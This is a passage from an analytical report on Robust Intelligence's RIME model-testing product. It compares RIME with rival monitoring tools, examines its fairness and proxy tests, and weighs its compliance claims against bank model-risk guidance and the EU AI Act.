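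ATC has a more basic problem with fraud, because it estimates accuracy rather than the share of frauds caught. In RIME's device-type example, even a perfect estimate of accuracy would drop by only 0.6 points if the model stopped catching fraud altogether.

### How different RIME was from its rivals

The research firm Gartner listed Robust Intelligence under explainability and model monitoring in a market guide. In a post about the guide, Robust Intelligence (2023) claimed a "fundamentally different approach" from other vendors, arguing that monitoring reveals problems only after a model has failed in production, whereas its own tests ran throughout development and use. This argument is fair for stress testing but much less convincing for continuous testing, which examined predictions after the model had made them, so an alert about a day's payments came too late to affect them.

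Fiddler, one of the monitoring vendors, described a very similar procedure in August 2022. Customers registered a baseline dataset and then sent production events, which Fiddler checked for drift, faulty data and loss of performance. Fiddler also tracked fairness, according to Datadog, which offered Fiddler's product in its marketplace. Fiddler's marketing covered models not yet in use as well, since its blog index, *Predictive AI*, lists a November 2022 post on the benefits of monitoring and explainability before deployment. A blog title is weak evidence of what the software could do, but it suggests that Robust Intelligence overstated the contrast.

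DataRobot also offered live checks on single rows. In June 2020, a year and a half before Robust Intelligence announced its $30 million round, it added "Humble AI" to its general platform for building and running models (DataRobot, 2020). Users wrote rules that the software applied to every row at prediction time. A rule could respond to an outlying number, an unexpected category or an uncertain prediction by counting the event, replacing the prediction with a chosen value or returning an error. DataRobot presented these rules as a supplement to drift monitoring, which needs data gathered over a longer period.

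RIME could repair an input before the model made a prediction, while DataRobot could replace the prediction itself. Replacing the prediction is easier to control because the bank decides the outcome in advance, for example by sending every uncertain payment to review. RIME's approach still uses the model's prediction but depends on a good replacement value for the input.

RIME's clearer advantage was that it generated its rules automatically from tests on the customer's own model. DataRobot's current manual, *Set up humility rules*, describes two automatic rules, one for uncertain predictions and one for outliers in the most important numeric column. By default, both only record the event. Users have to add any other rules themselves.

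DataRobot's *Robustness and Stability as Dimensions of Trusted AI* also recommends testing models before deployment with missing, unseen and slightly altered values. Its example is an insurance model trained on "Lexus" that receives "lexus", the same kind of capitalisation fault that Robust Intelligence used to promote RIME. The guide describes good practice, whereas RIME supplied ready-made tests for these faults.

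Much of the data testing was available for free. The Spanish bank BBVA published an open-source library, mercury-robust, whose manual page *Data Tests* covers drift, leakage, duplicate rows, mislabelled rows and performance by group. To find leakage, the library tries to predict the label from one column at a time, and the test fails if any column predicts it almost perfectly. A failed test raises an error that can stop a program, so a bank could use the library to keep a bad batch of data from reaching its model.

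BBVA's default was better than RIME's subset test in one respect. It compares the best group with the worst, whereas RIME compared each group with the overall figure. The hypothetical model that misses every fraud on mobile devices could pass RIME's recall test, but it would fail a 10-point limit on the gap between groups, because it catches 26% of frauds on desktop computers.

| Tool | Before deployment | On each live row | On data over time |
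|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | Ready-made stress tests, including attacks | Flags, imputes or blocks the input | Repeats stress tests on slices of data |
| DataRobot | Advice on testing altered inputs | Counts the event, overrides the prediction or returns an error | Monitors drift |
| Fiddler | Promoted monitoring and explainability for this stage | No blocking described | Monitors drift, data faults and performance |
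| mercury-robust | Tests of data and group performance | No live filter described | Can test each new batch for drift |

RIME differed most clearly from these tools in its attack tests, which searched for the most damaging change to a row. BBVA's data tests and DataRobot's guide do not include such a search. But HopSkipJump was a published method, so a bank with capable staff could run it without RIME. RIME could also turn its results into model cards, but automatic reports were less distinctive because DataRobot generated compliance documents for models on its platform.

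Other rivals offered some of the same functions. Evidently and Deepchecks were open-source libraries with ready-made checks that compared one dataset with another. Arize and WhyLabs focused on monitoring, while TruEra combined monitoring with testing and explaining models during development. Arthur, another monitoring vendor, later turned to language models, as Robust Intelligence did. A sales page comparing Arthur with Arize advertises evaluation, monitoring and a firewall for language models, but it gives little information about what either company offered for a fraud model in RIME's years.

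At least two of these vendors no longer operate as independent companies. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, bought TruEra in 2024, the year Cisco bought Robust Intelligence. WhyLabs closed in 2025 after releasing its platform as open-source software.

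## Compliance reports, the risk-management pitch and the customers

RIME's downloadable model cards drew on the results of its stress tests, including a set of fairness tests. Robust Intelligence offered the cards for internal and external documentation, to "help companies comply with AI regulatory standards". How much a card helped depended on what the fairness tests could detect and what regulators wanted to know.

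### The fairness tests

The fairness tests compared groups by a protected feature, a column such as sex or race on which a firm must not discriminate. The test for demographic parity compared how often the model gave each group a positive prediction, such as "approve the loan". In Robust Intelligence's example, three cats receive predictions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and three dogs receive 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. After rounding to 0 or 1, the model selects one cat in three (33%) and two dogs in three (66% in the manual). The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is

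(1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 0.5

RIME's default threshold was 0.8, so the model fails. But six rows are too few to show bias. With three positive predictions among three cats and three dogs, an equal split is impossible, so the test would fail whichever animals the model selected. The threshold can be lenient on large datasets. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply for loans and a lender approves 50% of the men and 40.5% of the women, it passes with a ratio of 0.81, although 9,500 more men than women get loans.

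Robust Intelligence attributed the threshold to the "four-fifths law", which is a rule of thumb, not a law. It comes from US hiring guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), agencies "generally" treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. HR-Guide's *EEO*, a guide to employment law, describes the rule as an administrative convenience that courts have criticised. A ratio above 0.8 therefore does not prove that a hiring model is lawful, and the agencies did not write the rule for loans or insurance. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its version from January 2027 but had not yet issued a final rule.

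The result also depends on which outcome the model counts as positive. Suppose a bank approves 98% of men and 90% of women. If "positive" means approval, the ratio is 0.92 and the model passes. If the model instead predicts default and the bank refuses everyone it flags, the positive rates are 2% for men and 10% for women, so the ratio is 0.2. The test then reports men as the disadvantaged group because their rate is lower.

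Demographic parity does not depend on whether the predictions are right. RIME's equalised odds test used labels to compare the share of actual positives that the model caught and the share of negatives that it wrongly flagged. The two tests can give different results even for a perfect model. Suppose 60% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 42% in another, and the model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group, so it passes equalised odds, but its approval ratio is 0.7, so it fails demographic parity. Robust Intelligence recommended demographic parity when the user believes the groups' underlying rates should be equal, even if the data show otherwise.

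RIME also tested combinations of two protected features. Suppose a model approves 30 of 100 black women, 70 of 100 black men, 70 of 100 white women and 30 of 100 white men. The approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so a test on sex or race alone would show no disparity. The combined test would show that black women and white men are approved at a rate of 30%.

### Features that stand in for a protected one

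Other columns can reveal a protected attribute even after its own column is removed from a model's inputs. A customer's title, for example, usually reveals their sex. RIME's proxy test looked for such columns using mutual information, which RIME also used to find data leakage.

Several columns together can reveal a trait even if none does alone. RIME therefore included a second test, which trained a logistic regression on the reference set to predict the protected feature from all the unprotected ones, then measured its accuracy on the evaluation set. High accuracy was a warning sign, but it should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. If 90% of a bank's customers belong to one group, that guess is right 90% of the time without using any proxy.

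Both tests show that the model has access to information about a protected trait, not that it uses that information. Another RIME test changed the protected value and checked whether predictions fell. If the bank has removed that column from the model's inputs, this test finds no change, even when postcodes give the model much the same information. The bank can still compare approval rates between groups if it keeps the protected column for testing. A lender that never recorded its customers' race could not run any of these tests on race.

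### What SR 11-7 expected of banks

Banks already had detailed guidance on testing models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve circulated as letter SR 11-7, covers the harm that can follow from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

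The regulators divided validation into three parts. A bank should check that a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what actually happened. In Robust Intelligence's *RIME model testing*, a table matches categories of tests to clauses of the guidance. Many of the matches are reasonable, but each left work for the bank:

| Expected under the 2011 guidance | What RIME could supply | What the bank still had to do |
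|---|---|---|
| Tests of accuracy and of behaviour over a range of inputs | Stress tests | Choose tests and thresholds that suit the model's purpose |
| Checks on the effect of small input changes | Transformation and attack tests | Decide how large an effect is acceptable |
| Ongoing monitoring | Continuous testing | Investigate alerts and cases where staff overruled the model |
| Comparison of predictions with outcomes | Performance tests, once labels arrived | Find the cause of errors and correct or replace the model |
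| Review by people with no stake in the result | Results for them to examine | Appoint reviewers with authority to challenge the developers |

Robust Intelligence usually claimed only that its suite "helps fulfill" the guidance. In its entry for the bias tests, however, it quoted the clause on validation by people who did not develop the model and have no stake in the result, and claimed that RIME's compliance tests fulfil it. Software cannot fulfil that clause, because the data scientist who built a model could run RIME, choose the thresholds and download the model card without anyone else looking at the results. In the earlier device-type example, a 10-point threshold allowed a model to pass the accuracy test while missing every fraud on mobile devices. An independent reviewer could have questioned that threshold. The regulators did allow developers to do some validation work, as long as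 an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks.

They also expected documentation of a model's purpose, theory and assumptions. RIME's tests could not provide this because they treated the model as a black box.

A bank that relied on RIME may have needed to validate it as well. The 2011 guidance extends validation to vendors' models and defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. That definition arguably covers RIME's estimates of accuracy without labels and its aggregate severity score, which a bank could not recompute from the manual.

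### The 2026 replacement for SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to change a model. It also recommends clear responsibility for each stage of a model's life and oversight of any outside help.

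Robust Intelligence had described SR 11-7 as a "key piece of regulation" that the Federal Reserve enforced. This overstated its status even then, because SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance. The new text explicitly sets no enforceable standards, and departing from it will not bring supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor control of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

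The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance leaves out generative models and AI agents because they are changing quickly. In a framework for bank examiners published that November, the OCC (2026) confirmed that the guidance applies to other AI models. The guidance therefore covers the fraud and credit models that RIME tested, but not the generative models and agents that Cisco AI Defense protects.

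### The FDA's principles and the EU AI Act

The manual's table also covers the US Food and Drug Administration's good machine learning practices, a set of principles for medical devices. Several matches here are weak. For example, one principle calls for tests under clinically relevant conditions. Robust Intelligence cites the reproducibility of its test suite, but a reproducible test can still use data unlike anything a hospital sees.

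Another principle requires training and test data to be independent. Robust Intelligence matches this principle to the leakage test, but that test might not detect that the same patient appears in both datasets.

The principle on representative patients has a similar problem. RIME's class-imbalance test compared each group's size with that of the largest group. In a dataset of 80% dogs, 19% cats and 1% rabbits, the score for rabbits is (80 − 1)/(80 + 1), or 0.975, close to the maximum of 1. But data for a disease that mostly affects older people should contain more older patients, so an imbalanced dataset may be representative.

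The table's boldest claim concerns the EU AI Act, which was still a draft when Robust Intelligence made the claim. The company stated that its full suite "fulfills this all-encompassing risk management system requirement". According to the manual's summary, such a system must identify and evaluate risks throughout a product's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and include measures to manage them. RIME could identify some technical faults and, through the firewall, act on a few of them. It could not detect that an employer was using a credit model to choose job candidates, because nothing in the reference or evaluation set would show it. Someone also has to decide which risks are acceptable and take responsibility for that decision.

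The claim about human oversight has the same weakness. Robust Intelligence cited its user-friendly interface and alerts, but an alert achieves little unless someone has the knowledge, time and authority to overrule the model. RIME's tests could provide evidence for a risk-management system but could not fulfil the requirement by themselves.

No RIME customer has yet had to meet the Act's high-risk duties. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

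### From "AI risk" to "AI risk management"

Robust Intelligence used two labels for its business, "ML integrity" and "AI risk management". The first describes an engineer's aim of having a model work as intended, while the second resembles "model risk management", for which banks already had dedicated staff and procedures.

The risk label developed gradually. In its December 2021 funding announcement, Robust Intelligence wrote about "AI risk" and about helping organisations "eliminate" risks, but did not use the phrase "AI risk management". The 2011 bank guidance warns that model risk cannot be eliminated, even with skilled modelling and robust validation. An undated Fast Company profile, *This company’s software is designed to protect against AI disasters*, describes a business "focused on mitigating AI risks". The profile is probably from 2023, because it mentions a contest to find AI bias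 held the previous year, which seems to be one held in late 2022.

Robust Intelligence probably adopted the new label for commercial reasons. Quality assurance, which had attracted Expedia, appeals to the people who build models. Selling the platform as risk management could also attract the people responsible for controlling those models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the phrase more weight in January 2023 by publishing its AI Risk Management Framework.

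The company then added citations of that framework to its manual. The recall test in Robust Intelligence's *Test Descriptions* has five NIST references. One of them, Measure 2.3, fits the test because it concerns measuring a system's performance in conditions like those in which it is used. Map 1.5, which appears on even the simplest performance tests, concerns how much risk an organisation is willing to accept. A test threshold can express that decision, but a vendor's default threshold does not show that the customer has made it.

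### The named customers

Most public information about RIME's customers comes from the company or its investors. In December 2021, Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m* reported "dozens of paying customers" but named only three. Fast Company and Warner named others.

| Customer | Source | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Expedia | Warner (first sale, September 2020); Globes (2021) | Checking models that predicted whether a customer would book |
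| PayPal | Globes (2021) | Not described |
| Tokio Marine, a Japanese insurer | Globes (2021) | Not described |
| JPMorgan Chase | Fast Company (probably won in 2022); Warner | A 2019 pitch exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models; later use not described |
| Deloitte | Fast Company (probably won in 2022); Warner | Not described |
| Hitachi | Fast Company (probably won in 2022) | Not described |
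| Intuit and the US government | Warner (by January 2023) | Not described |

None of these sources quotes a customer. The most detailed account is of Expedia. Warner reports that its vice-president of data science employed many researchers with doctorates but little coding expertise, and hoped RIME would find faults in their models. Warner explains why Expedia bought the product but does not say whether it worked. JPMorgan Chase turned the company down at first, after one of the bank's engineers concluded that it did not need such a product. Warner reports that the bank returned after the pandemic began, but not what it then bought or which models it tested.

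The consulting firm's seven-figure deal, which fell into doubt in January 2023, suggests that a large customer was willing to pay that much. But Warner does not report that the firm signed, and Sequoia, which published Warner's account, had invested in Robust Intelligence. Singer told Warner that other customers paused their spending because they did not want to put money into non-generative AI. Customers who had measured large savings from RIME would have had less reason to pause, although a general change in budgets could also explain the pauses.

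The closest thing to a case study concerns an unnamed client that supplied fraud models to banks. Singer told Globes that installing the AI Firewall revealed errors when a country code arrived as "us" instead of "US". The fault is specific and plausible, but Globes does not report how many payments it affected, how much money the banks lost or how much fixing it improved the results. Singer also said the company saved customers "a great deal of time and money", without giving a figure.

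There appears to be no published case study of RIME with measured results, though a customer could have produced one fairly easily. In the opening fraud example, if the firewall's repairs had raised the catch rate on faulty payments from 40% to 80%, the overall catch rate would have risen by 0.2 × 40, or 8 percentage points. The bank could have checked this by scoring the same payments with and without the repairs, then comparing both sets of scores with the frauds cardholders later reported.
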